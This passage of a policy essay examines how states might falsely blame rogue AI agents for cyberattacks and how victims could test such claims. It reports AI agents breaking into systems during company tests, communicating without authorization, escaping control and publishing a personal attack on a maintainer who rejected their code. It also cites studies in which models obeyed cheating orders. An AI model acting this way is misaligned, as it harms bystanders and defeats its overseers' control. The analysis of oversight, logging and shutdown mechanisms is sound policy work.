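The 20% starting figure can also change. When investigators verify that an AI acted alone, other victims have reason to think that a rogue AI may have caused their own case. This helps the next operator who blames an AI, whether or not the operator is telling the truth. The table repeats the calculation with three invented starting probabilities.

| Chance of a rogue AI before any statement | Belief after the claim if *q* = 0.1 | If *q* = 0.5 | If *q* = 1 |
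|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| 40% | 87% | 57% | 40% |

If half of guilty operators falsely blame a rogue AI, a victim that considers rogue AIs rare will give an operator's claim a 10% chance of being true. A victim that has read about many real accidents will give the same claim a 57% chance, so reports of real accidents make a false claim more believable even when the story hasn't changed.

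Reports of real incidents continued in 2026. In September, Satter and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that researchers had found more websites where OpenAI's agents had communicated without permission. They noted that this fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

Such a report should raise a victim's estimate of how often agents stray from their tasks, but it should do much less to persuade the port's government that an agent would stop cranes by accident. The best-documented break-ins of 2026 also happened during AI companies' own tests, so they are better evidence about AI companies than about a military cyber unit. A victim that counts every stray agent as the same kind of accident will overestimate the chance of an accident from the start and be too easy to fool.

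Undetected lies also distort the count of real AI accidents. If the port's government publicly accepts a false story to keep the peace, other governments may record the case as a real accident. They will then find the next such story more plausible, and they will have one fewer known lie to learn from. Exposing the lie would instead make listeners more suspicious of every later claim. If exposed lies led the port's government to raise its estimate of *q* from 0.1 to 0.5, an honest operator's credibility would fall from 71% to 33% at the same starting probability.

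### The liar's dividend

Politicians can make a similar excuse by saying that damaging evidence about them is fake. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty party gets when public awareness of fakes makes true evidence easier to dismiss. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured this benefit in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults.

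Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the studies, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a response in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was fake. In one version, the politician emphasised that it is hard to know what is true nowadays. In the other, the politician accused opponents of a smear. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

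After people read a written report of the scandal, the false claim about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and the one about opponents raised it by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists would call these effects small to medium. In the first study, about 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a false claim of fakery.

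The lie was much less useful against video. Only one of four tests found a gain. That test used the version that blamed opponents, in a study just after the 2022 midterm elections. People may trust what they can see, but the wording of the excuses also differed. After a written report the politician only had to deny the story, while after a video he had to assert that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim.

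Schiff and colleagues found weaker evidence that the lie changed what people believed. In the last study, 44% of those who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35–36% of those who saw a false claim. Three earlier studies found no clear change in belief, perhaps because they asked a vaguer question, but support for the politician usually rose. Some participants may have wanted a reason to forgive the politician more than they wanted to know what had happened. A victim's government that would rather not retaliate is in a similar position.

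Claiming fakery worked better than apologising, by 0.10 standard deviations, but not clearly better than a plain denial that didn't mention fakes. So most of the benefit may come from denying the story, and mentioning new technology may add little.

The difference between text and video may still matter when a foreign ministry blames a rogue AI, even though the ministry doesn't need to call the evidence fake. The evidence of an order to an AI agent is usually a prompt or a log, which the public would see as text that anyone could have typed. A recording of a general giving the order would be closer to the videos in the experiments, and harder to dismiss. If the results carry over, the evidence against a rogue AI excuse will usually be the kind that people find easier to dismiss.

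The same confusion may not help honest people. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a politician who has to rebut an actual deepfake may get no "truth-teller's dividend" either.

President Trump gave a well-known example in September 2025, after a video spread online of somebody dropping a black bag from an upper window of the White House. A White House official told Time that it showed a contractor doing routine maintenance. Trump said the video was probably AI-generated, although his own staff had confirmed it was real, as Smith (2025) noted in Fortune. He added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI," according to Newsday.

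He introduced this as one of the problems with AI, so he may have been complaining or joking. He was talking about AI that makes fake pictures, not AI that attacks on its own, and nothing important depended on the answer. The remark shows that a head of state had noticed how convenient AI is to blame, but it is not evidence that any state has blamed a rogue AI for an attack.

### Whether people punish a machine's owner less

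Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested an audience's reaction more directly in *Hiding Behind Machines*. In 2019 they gave 149 participants ten logic puzzles in a laboratory at a German university. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. For about half of them the delegate was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm with the same error rate as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4.

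When the result was bad, people in the algorithm group received an average reward of 12.96 units if they had delegated to the algorithm and 8.53 if they had used their own answers. In the other group, the averages were 8.26 for people who had delegated to a person and 7.29 for those who had used their own answers. Only the difference in the algorithm group was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people may avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

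This conclusion goes further than their tests support. They compared delegating with not delegating within each group, but did not report a test of whether the benefit was larger for machines than for people. A result can be significant in one group and not in the other even if the true effects are similar. The sums were also small (4.43 units is about 44 cents), and the "punishment" was mostly a smaller reward. Participants didn't appear to exploit the effect either, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

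The participants also had no reason to suspect a lie. They knew that the algorithm had really chosen the wrong answer, and nobody could have secretly ordered it to fail. The experiment therefore tests how people treat someone when they believe that person's machine made a mistake. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's survey of national security experts also presented an accident as a fact, but those experts thought retaliation was more deserved when an AI-enabled weapon was involved. People may be more lenient when a machine fails at a puzzle than when soldiers die.

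### How vague instructions make denials technically true

Researchers have also tested whether people behave worse when they can leave the details to a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the main ones, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

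Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others gave the job to a simple program, and Köbis and colleagues varied how they had to instruct it:

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

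The people who turned the dial towards profit could truthfully have said that they never told the program to misreport a roll. But most of them wanted the extra money, and they could see that the program would have to get it somehow.

An official who tells an agent to put pressure on the port's trade, and doesn't ask how, is in much the same position. Vague instructions could therefore lead to more denials that are literally true but misleading. A victim who hears "nobody told it to do that" would have to ask what instructions the agent did receive.

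The results were less alarming when participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, which is closer to how people use AI agents today. They asked the AI to cheat about a quarter of the time, and in the die-roll task they asked a machine to cheat no more often than they asked a human helper. The vague dial seems to have lowered people's standards more than using a machine did in itself.

The difference in obedience was larger. When told to cheat fully, human helpers obeyed about 25–40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models obeyed about 60–95% of the time, depending on the task. Köbis and colleagues used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and explicit prohibitions made the models much less likely to cheat. But if a human hacker would refuse an order to endanger dockworkers and an AI agent would obey it, AI could increase the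 number of directed attacks as well as accidents. More directed attacks would lower the starting probability that a rogue AI was to blame.

### How far the experiments apply to states

The participants in these studies judged politicians in their own country, strangers in a laboratory or their own chance to earn a few cents. None of the studies asked government officials to judge another government's claim that its AI had acted alone.

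The liar's dividend probably applies best to public opinion. Schiff and colleagues found that a false claim won over some supporters of the opposing party, so an excuse can work even on people who don't like the speaker. If the port's voters react the same way, their government will face less pressure to retaliate. But American voters may be more forgiving of a politician from the other party than voters would be of a foreign state that has just killed two of their compatriots.

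Each participant saw one accusation and one response, but the port's officials would hear intelligence analysts, allies and security companies argue about the ministry's statement for weeks. In a further experiment, the researchers who measured the liar's dividend found that a fact-check could eliminate it. Officials can also remember what the same ministry said after the last incident.

The results on delegation are harder to apply to officials. Participants in the die-roll experiments risked only their opinion of themselves. An official who sends out an agent with a vague order risks a career or a war, which should encourage caution. The official may also believe that the attack is patriotic, and so not need a vague order to avoid feeling guilty. The experiments show that vague instructions can make wrongdoing easier for ordinary people, but not how often officials would take advantage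 of that.

### People who posed as AI on Moltbook

Two disputes in early 2026 show how false claims of AI autonomy can make people doubt a claim that is probably true. The first was over Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some posts appeared to show agents becoming conscious, founding religions and declaring their hostility to humanity. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Elon Musk saw the site's launch as a very early stage of the "singularity", but also that some people appeared to be posing as AIs on the site.

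Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested this on a large scale. Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left to itself should post at a fairly steady rhythm, while a person who keeps stepping in will disrupt it. For each account, Li measured how much the gaps between posts varied relative to their average length. Gaps of four, four and four hours would score zero, while gaps of one, one and ten hours, which have the same average, would score about one.

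Li applied this method to 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments and concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". Only 15.3% of the active agents counted as autonomous.

This mostly settles where the viral stories came from, but not who wrote each post. A person could schedule posts to look regular, or tell an agent once to preach a new religion and then leave it alone. The method is better at detecting continuing human involvement than an instruction given at the start.

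The people behind the Moltbook posts credited an AI with what they had written, probably for attention or fun. Although they weren't trying to escape blame for an attack, they made it harder to believe the next story about an AI doing something startling on its own.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent then published a long post attacking his character. He wrote that the agent had acted autonomously and that he didn't know who owned it.

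When Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026) drew attention to the MJ Rathbun case, a commenter replied that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt. 404 Media described the large amount of human activity on Moltbook and then called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent".

Shambaugh reported on The Shamblog that he and a reader had reconstructed the account's activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. They found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, which no single person could easily have done, and had published the attack eight hours after starting. But Shambaugh acknowledged that the log didn't show whether somebody had told the agent to hit back at people who rejected its work.

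The agent's operator then came forward anonymously and in effect made an own-system claim. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment", mostly sent it very short messages, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence of the statement says that the operator "did tell it what to say", though the context suggests that a "not" is missing. The operator also shared a document defining the agent's personality, which called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down, but also not to be an "asshole".

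In his final post on the case, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh gave his own odds:

- 75% that the agent wrote the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it
- 20% that the operator directed or approved it
- 5% that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI, or prompted it by hand in a chat

Li supported the 5% partly with an estimate from Tsinghua University, where he works, that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. He was using pretence on one website as a reason to doubt an event on another.

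The operator's denial contributed little to the 75%, because a guilty operator could have written the same statement and nobody could punish an anonymous person for lying. Shambaugh relied more on evidence that would have been harder to fake, such as how quickly the agent had produced long posts, the errors in them, and how much their style differed from the operator's own writing. As reasons for doubt, he noted that the operator had waited six days to come forward and had released no private activity logs. The operator had also switched between AI models from several companies, so no single company could have supplied the whole record.

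Nobody has publicly settled the dispute. The agent has stopped working on GitHub. Weiss's March interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, records Shambaugh's view that the operator's account was "more probable than not". The operator was still anonymous, and Shambaugh thought identifying them would require subpoenas to GitHub and Google.

Even if the account is true, the case doesn't perfectly fit the definition of a rogue AI. The operator wrote or tolerated the agent's combative personality and left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. The operator may not have wanted the attack, but doesn't seem to have objected much once it happened.

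Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether a person or an AI made the decision, because either way AI has made personal attacks easy to carry out and hard to trace. That view is reasonable for someone worried about the next victim of harassment, but the port's government would need to know who decided. It might go to war if a person did, and ask for technical help if an AI did.

### When a true warning meets disbelief

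Suppose now that the neighbour's agent really has escaped and is still spreading. The neighbour's engineers offer the port's government a list of infected machines and a program that will shut the agent down. If the port's government thinks the escape is a cover story, running the program would be reckless, because it could be a second attack. The government will want its own experts to inspect both the list and the program first.

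The delay could give the agent time to spread. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of networks it controlled doubled every six hours. After two days of checking, one infected network would have become 256. Hugging Face had no reason to treat OpenAI's warning about stolen credentials as a trick, because the two companies were business partners, but the port's government would not have that kind of trust in its neighbour.

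A government that disbelieves the warning may also prepare for the wrong emergency. Players in RAND's exercise considered confronting China incompatible with asking for its help against a rogue AI. A disbelieving government might cut off communications with the neighbour's engineers, who know the agent best. If it attacked the laboratory's computers, it might destroy both the means of stopping the agent and the records that could prove the ministry's innocence.

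By the earlier arithmetic, if every guilty operator blames an AI, the port's government remains 80% sure that somebody ordered the attack. If its threshold for retaliating is 75%, it retaliates every time, and one retaliation in five is for an accident. In those cases the neighbour would know that it had ordered nothing, and might see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack that it had to answer.

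Disbelief could also discourage operators from admitting accidents. Suppose that an operator who reports an escape pays 1 in compensation if the victim believes the report and suffers 10 in sanctions if it doesn't. An operator who stays silent pays nothing unless the victim finds out, in which case the punishment is 12. Using the earlier figures for belief, an operator who wants to keep the expected cost down would decide as follows:

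| Share of guilty operators who blame an AI | Chance that the victim believes a true report | Expected cost of reporting | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 3.6 | 30% |
| 50% | 33% | 7.0 | 58% |
| 100% | 20% | 8.2 | 68% |

As more operators falsely blame an AI, an honest operator has to be more certain of getting caught before it makes sense to confess. When honest operators stay silent as a result, a smaller share of the remaining claims is true. Suppose that 20 of every 100 operators are innocent and 80 are guilty. If half of each group blames an AI, 10 of the 50 claims are true. That is 20%, the same as the share of innocent operators overall, so the claim is no longer evidence of innocence, even though half of the guilty operators don't make it.

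There is no sign so far that an AI company has kept quiet because it feared people wouldn't believe it. Embarrassment, legal risk or ignorance could explain a late disclosure like that of the Medicare breach. Few critics doubted OpenAI when it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

Even so, an operator that kept quiet would deprive others of a useful warning. If OpenAI had said nothing because it expected nobody to believe it, Anthropic might not have searched its old test records and found its own break-ins.

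## What would make true claims checkable and false claims costly?

Treating AI accidents leniently encourages attackers to claim them falsely, while treating them harshly gives honest operators a reason to keep quiet. A moderate penalty doesn't solve this if it is the same for everyone who admits an accident. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an operator who hides an escape suffers a punishment of 12 if the victim finds out. An honest operator will report the escape only if the penalty for reporting is less than 12 times the chance of discovery. A guilty state will attack and call it an accident if the attack's value to it exceeds that same penalty.

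| Price of every admission | An honest operator reports if the chance of discovery is above | A guilty state profits from any attack worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1 |
| 5 | 42% | 5 |
| 10 | 83% | 10 |

At a price of 1, most honest operators would come forward, but a hostile state could attack and use the excuse for almost nothing. At a price of 10, a hostile state would use the excuse only for a valuable attack, but an honest operator would come forward only if discovery was very likely. To deter attacks without discouraging honest operators from coming forward, the port's government has to make the excuse more expensive for liars than for honest operators, or protect itself in ways that work whether or not the operator is lying.

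### Paying for the damage whatever the cause

The excuse helps an operator less if the operator has to pay for the damage whether or not anyone ordered it. International law already goes some way towards this. A state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory don't cause serious harm in other countries, and it can breach this duty by failing to prevent harm it should have foreseen.

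In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Albania denied laying the mines, and the International Court of Justice never established who laid them. In 1949 the court still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

Some rules make a state liable even if it was careful. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million. The Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million without accepting liability.

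No treaty makes states liable in this way for their AI agents. Governments also disagree about whether the general duty to prevent harm binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of UN experts listed a version of that duty only as a voluntary norm.

Under either kind of rule, an attacker would gain less by claiming that its AI system had acted on its own. If the port's neighbour admitted that the agent belonged to it, it would have to pay for the cranes and compensate the dockworkers' families. It would still have a reason to lie, because blaming the agent would spare it any extra punishment for a deliberate attack.

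Liability would do much less to weaken a claim that an unknown system was responsible, since the port's government would first have to show whose agent it was. It could even make that claim more common by increasing what an operator loses by admitting ownership. A heavier penalty for concealment would offset this. If the punishment for hiding an escape rose from 12 to 40, an operator who would lose 10 by admitting it would report it whenever the chance of discovery was above 25%. But the penalty should apply only from the time the operator knew, since operators may not find out immediately. OpenAI was unaware for at least a week that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

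American law has changed more on civil liability than on criminal liability. According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a recent California law generally stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from escaping civil liability solely because the AI acted autonomously. An executive order of June 2026 told the Justice Department to prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled intrusions under existing laws, but created no new offences.

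Prosecutors therefore still have to prove what the defendant knew or intended. They may be able to use "willful blindness", a doctrine that treats people as knowing what they deliberately avoided finding out. Alston & Bird thinks this could matter when an organisation deploys a capable agent and avoids asking how it gets results. Ignoring earlier warnings or switching off safety controls could also count against an operator. When the firm wrote in late July, no court had decided a criminal case under the main American hacking law in which an agent hacked on its own.

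The firm advises companies to keep their agents' prompts, permissions and activity logs, partly because these records can show what the company intended. The same records can also show that staff ignored an alarm, so a careless company might be tempted to keep fewer unless the law requires it to keep them all.

These laws mostly cover companies and individuals. They would have little effect on the port's neighbour, because states are generally immune from one another's courts when they act as governments.

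### Reporting an accident before the victim finds it

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a more dangerous version of the problem, since either could have mistaken an accident with a nuclear weapon for the start of a war. On September 30, 1971, they signed an agreement on what to do about such accidents, and it took effect the same day.

| Event | What the two governments had to do |
|---|---|
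| An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war | Notify each other immediately; the weapon's owner also had to make every effort to disarm or destroy it |
| Unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, that could create a risk of war | Notify each other immediately |
| A planned missile launch beyond a country's own territory and towards the other country | Give advance notice |
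| Other unexplained nuclear incidents | Act in a way that reduced the chance of misinterpretation; either could ask the other for information |

Each government also promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, though only as it considered necessary, according to PNND, a network of parliamentarians who support nuclear disarmament. They would send urgent messages over the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement had no time limit and that the two governments agreed to consult each other on questions that arose.

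The agreement required each government to warn the other about "unexplained" incidents, so neither had to find the cause before calling. The same rule would suit AI agents, whose operators may need weeks to understand what happened. The agreement included no promise to forgive accidents. It also gave neither side the right to inspect the other's weapons or records, so it offered little protection against a lie.

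Governments later wrote a broader rule for nuclear power. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Five months later, governments signed a convention that requires a state to promptly notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and any countries that might be affected when an accident could spread radiation across a border. The state must report when and where the accident happened and how much radioactivity it suspects has escaped. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

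An early warning is better evidence than an explanation given after the attack is discovered, because it helps the victim stop the attack. Suppose that half of innocent operators report an escape before the victim has found the agent, but only 5% of guilty ones do. If the port's government initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a rogue AI is responsible, an early report should raise that to 71%, and the lack of one should lower it to 12%.

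That second figure is unfair to honest operators who, like OpenAI, notice too late. A guilty state could also send its warning two minutes before the cranes fell. The port's officials would therefore have to consider whether a warning arrived, how much time it gave them, and when the operator could have known.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have published few details. In September 2026 their negotiators discussed a notification system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). The two governments announced the agreement that month, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described it in one sentence, as a communication channel for "AI-related incidents".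 The White House called them "SI incidents" because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a new dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents required a warning or what should happen after one. It cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin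 of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) wrote on November 28 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. If the promise holds, it could make one version of the excuse more damaging to use, because a military that blamed its own AI for a major attack would also be admitting that it had broken the promise.

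Earlier channels between the United States and China often failed when most needed. American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. A separate military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describe these failures in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written before the September agreement. They recommend using an AI channel regularly for small matters so that it works in an emergency.

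The American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a model for this. Their staff test the line with human contact every two hours, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the centers have proved their worth, but acknowledge that it is hard to measure how much the centers have reduced the risk of war.

Elmgren and Koh want the AI channel to be voluntary, run by civilian agencies and limited to technical facts. They write that it is "not a venue for attribution", and would have clearly hostile acts by a state handled elsewhere. This should make honest operators more willing to report, because a warning would not amount to a confession. However, nobody would use the channel to challenge a false report, and the two governments in the port case would disagree about whether their dispute belonged there.

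In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a wider arrangement that would include consultation and review after an incident. Officials could then question a report instead of only receiving it. They model the arrangement on a US–China agreement on military encounters at sea and would include technical, industry and military representatives.

The port's country and its neighbour could use the US–China channel only if they were the US and China. AI has no equivalent of the 1986 nuclear convention.

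### Letting outsiders inspect the evidence

An operator could make its claim more believable by letting outsiders test it. By the earlier calculation, if every guilty operator blames an AI, the port government's estimate of the chance that the claim is true stays at 20% after it hears the claim. Suppose inspectors examine every claim, and true claims pass 90% of the time and false ones 10%.

In 100 attacks, 20 operators are innocent and 18 of them pass, as do eight of the 80 guilty operators. So 18 of the 26 claims that pass are true, or 69%. Of the 74 that fail, only two are true. After a pass, the government's confidence that somebody ordered the attack falls from 80% to 31%, below the 75% it requires before retaliating.

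Inspection can also leave dishonest operators worse off than honest ones. Suppose that 90% of honest claims and 10% of false ones pass inspection. An operator pays 1 in compensation if its claim passes and suffers a loss of 15 if it fails, while a guilty state that makes no claim loses 10. A guilty state would lose 13.6 on average by making a false claim, so it does better to make none. An honest operator loses 2.4 on average by making a claim, and should report an escape if the chance of discovery is above 20%. One honest operator in ten would still suffer the full penalty, which is a serious problem if the penalty is a military strike.

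These results depend mostly on how many lies the inspectors catch. The table keeps the pass rate for true claims at 90%:

| False claims that pass | Chance that a claim is true after it passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 20% |

If the suspect chooses what the inspectors see, a large share of false claims could pass inspection. Even the outside researchers who confirmed OpenAI's account depended on OpenAI for their transcripts. A foreign ministry that had ordered the attack could prepare false transcripts.

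Governments may depend on an AI developer for information about its model, even when the developer is in their own country. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. The players had no reliable way to evaluate the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Their government had also publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against it would have meant admitting a failure. The players wanted independent technical experts and a more reliable flow of information from developers. Governments could, for example, make public funding conditional on the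 developer sharing more information.

The port's inspectors would likewise need records that the neighbour doesn't control. They could compare the ministry's transcripts with the port's own network logs, a cloud company's bills and, if the agent used a hosted model, the vendor's copy of the prompts. A second inspection that relied on the same ministry files would add much less than one that used the vendor's records.

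Operators would also have to preserve the evidence before anything went wrong. Just Security recommends detailed, tamper-proof logs for any AI systems in the new American programme of private cyber operations. A military unit could compute a short code, called a hash, from each day's logs and deposit it with a neutral country. The hash wouldn't reveal what the logs contain, but changing the logs later would produce a different hash. If the unit's AI agent escaped, inspectors could check that nobody had rewritten the logs afterwards. They still couldn't tell whether an officer had given the real order aloud, or whether the unit had kept a second set of logs.

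### Military secrets

The systems that inspectors most need to examine would be the hardest for them to access. According to Just Security, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 that allow eight companies to make AI models available on its classified networks, including those for top-secret operations. Even an honest general would be reluctant to show a foreign inspector the records of an AI agent that ran on these networks.

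Arms control offers a partial solution. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice inspection, and the inspected state can cover sensitive equipment or limit access to some rooms. Inspectors of an AI agent could similarly see its original instructions and its route to the port, while a neutral expert blacked out the names of other targets. But no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so even an agreed procedure may go unused.

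A country's own legislature could also check its government's claims. Just Security proposes that the American programme tell congressional committees when an AI operation exceeds its limits. Members of Congress with security clearances could then compare the president's public account with the secret one. Lying would be riskier for an administration, although a foreign victim would have to trust the committees to speak up. A country without an independent legislature could not offer this check.

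### What the operator does after the claim

What an operator does after claiming that its AI acted on its own can be better evidence than the claim itself. For example, a guilty state can write the same apology as an innocent one, but it may be less willing to give up the weapon it used.

An operator that blames a rogue agent should at least stop it. Under the 1971 agreement, the owner of a nuclear weapon had to try to make it harmless without waiting for an investigation into who was to blame. An innocent operator usually wants to stop its agent anyway, but a guilty one would have to end an attack it wanted. A state could still switch off the agent in the port and keep another copy for later, so the port's government would want evidence that the operator had stopped every copy. Just Security recommends that such systems have a means of intervention or shutdown before anyone tests or uses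 them. An operator with these controls could act faster and would have less excuse for delay.

Compensation is weaker evidence of innocence, because a rich state that wanted the port to fail could treat the payment as part of the cost of the attack. But the dockworkers' families need the money whichever story is true, and a prompt payment makes the attack less profitable. The neighbour should be able to pay without admitting that it gave an order, as the Soviet Union paid Canada without admitting liability.

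The port's government would probably learn more from whether the neighbour helped to contain the agent. The neighbour could hand over a list of infected machines, the passwords the agent had stolen and the software flaws it had used. A state planning further attacks would lose access to other networks by sharing this information. Some honest operators would also refuse, because an innocent military might want to keep those flaws secret for its own operations.

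Suppose 80% of innocent operators give this kind of help, but only 20% of guilty ones do. If a claim has passed inspection and has a 69% chance of being true, this help raises the chance to 90%. That assumes the two tests are independent. A state that prepared well enough to fool the inspectors might also have prepared a convincing list of infected machines, and then the help would be much weaker evidence.

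Engineers from both countries could do some of this work together. Before trusting the neighbour's shutdown program, the port's engineers could read its source code and test it on an isolated copy of one infected machine. If it worked, they could use it elsewhere while the neighbour's engineers explained which systems the program would contact. The port's engineers would learn how the agent worked as well as how to stop it, and might notice if the list left out machines the agent still controlled.

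An honest operator would have to spend time and money on this cooperation and reveal some secrets. The port's government should therefore offer something in return, such as a promise not to impose sanctions while the work continues. Giving the promise a fixed end date would make it harder for a guilty state to stall.

### When a state refuses

The neighbour may refuse every request. How strongly this suggests guilt depends on how often honest operators would also refuse. Suppose all 80 guilty operators reject inspection. If only two of the 20 innocent ones do, an operator that refuses has a 2% chance of being innocent. If 10 do, because they have military secrets to protect, the chance is 11%. Inspection that protects secrets therefore also makes refusal stronger evidence of guilt, because honest operators have less reason to refuse.

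In the Corfu Channel case, the court recognised that Britain could not easily gather direct proof in territory that Albania controlled, and allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. But Britain also refused to hand over some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it.

The port's government could similarly treat the neighbour's refusal as one reason for suspicion, alongside the two countries' quarrel and any earlier accidents, but not as proof of an order. It could demand compensation for the neighbour's failure to control the agent, which doesn't require such proof, and reserve harsher measures for stronger evidence. It would then avoid retaliating in full for what might be an accident, but the neighbour would still face consequences for refusing to cooperate.

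But winning the argument doesn't guarantee payment. In 1949 the court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000, and the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

A refusal to share logs is harder to interpret when the neighbour says it has none because the agent was never its own. The port's government would first have to trace the agent, for example through a model vendor. If the trace led back to the neighbour, the denial would have been wrong but might have been an honest mistake. A duty to correct such mistakes promptly would help. The neighbour could say once that the agent wasn't its own, but if it kept saying so after seeing the trace, the port's government could punish it for concealment without having to prove who ordered the attack.

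### Defences that work against both

Disconnecting the cranes, changing the stolen passwords and checking other ports for the same agent would help no matter who was to blame. They also don't penalise an operator for telling the truth, so they don't discourage honest reporting.

Good defences also make lying less profitable. An attack that is worth 5 to the neighbour when it succeeds is worth only 1 on average if the port stops four out of five attempts. Even the smallest penalty in the first table would then cancel the gain.

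Governments have to prepare for this in advance. In the European exercises, officials didn't know which critical systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold. Shamir and colleagues report that the players found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence. Their ideas for protecting infrastructure included restricting access to the AI model and simulating attacks on critical systems.

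In the second part of the exercise, the organisers introduced a rival model that was just as capable but open-weight, with few safety restrictions. The players could no longer limit the damage by pressuring FlowGPT's developer. A government facing an agent that runs on such a model would likewise have to rely more on its own defences.

Isolation also has drawbacks. A port that disconnects its cranes may have to move containers by hand, and that disruption might be enough to satisfy a hostile state. Officials could reduce it by separating the cranes from the office network in advance and practising manual operation, so they could cut one connection without closing the whole port.

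Victims pay for most of these measures, and some can't afford them. Regional utilities and hospitals have often struggled to adopt even standard security practices, and a state that can't break into the port's systems may target a utility or hospital next.
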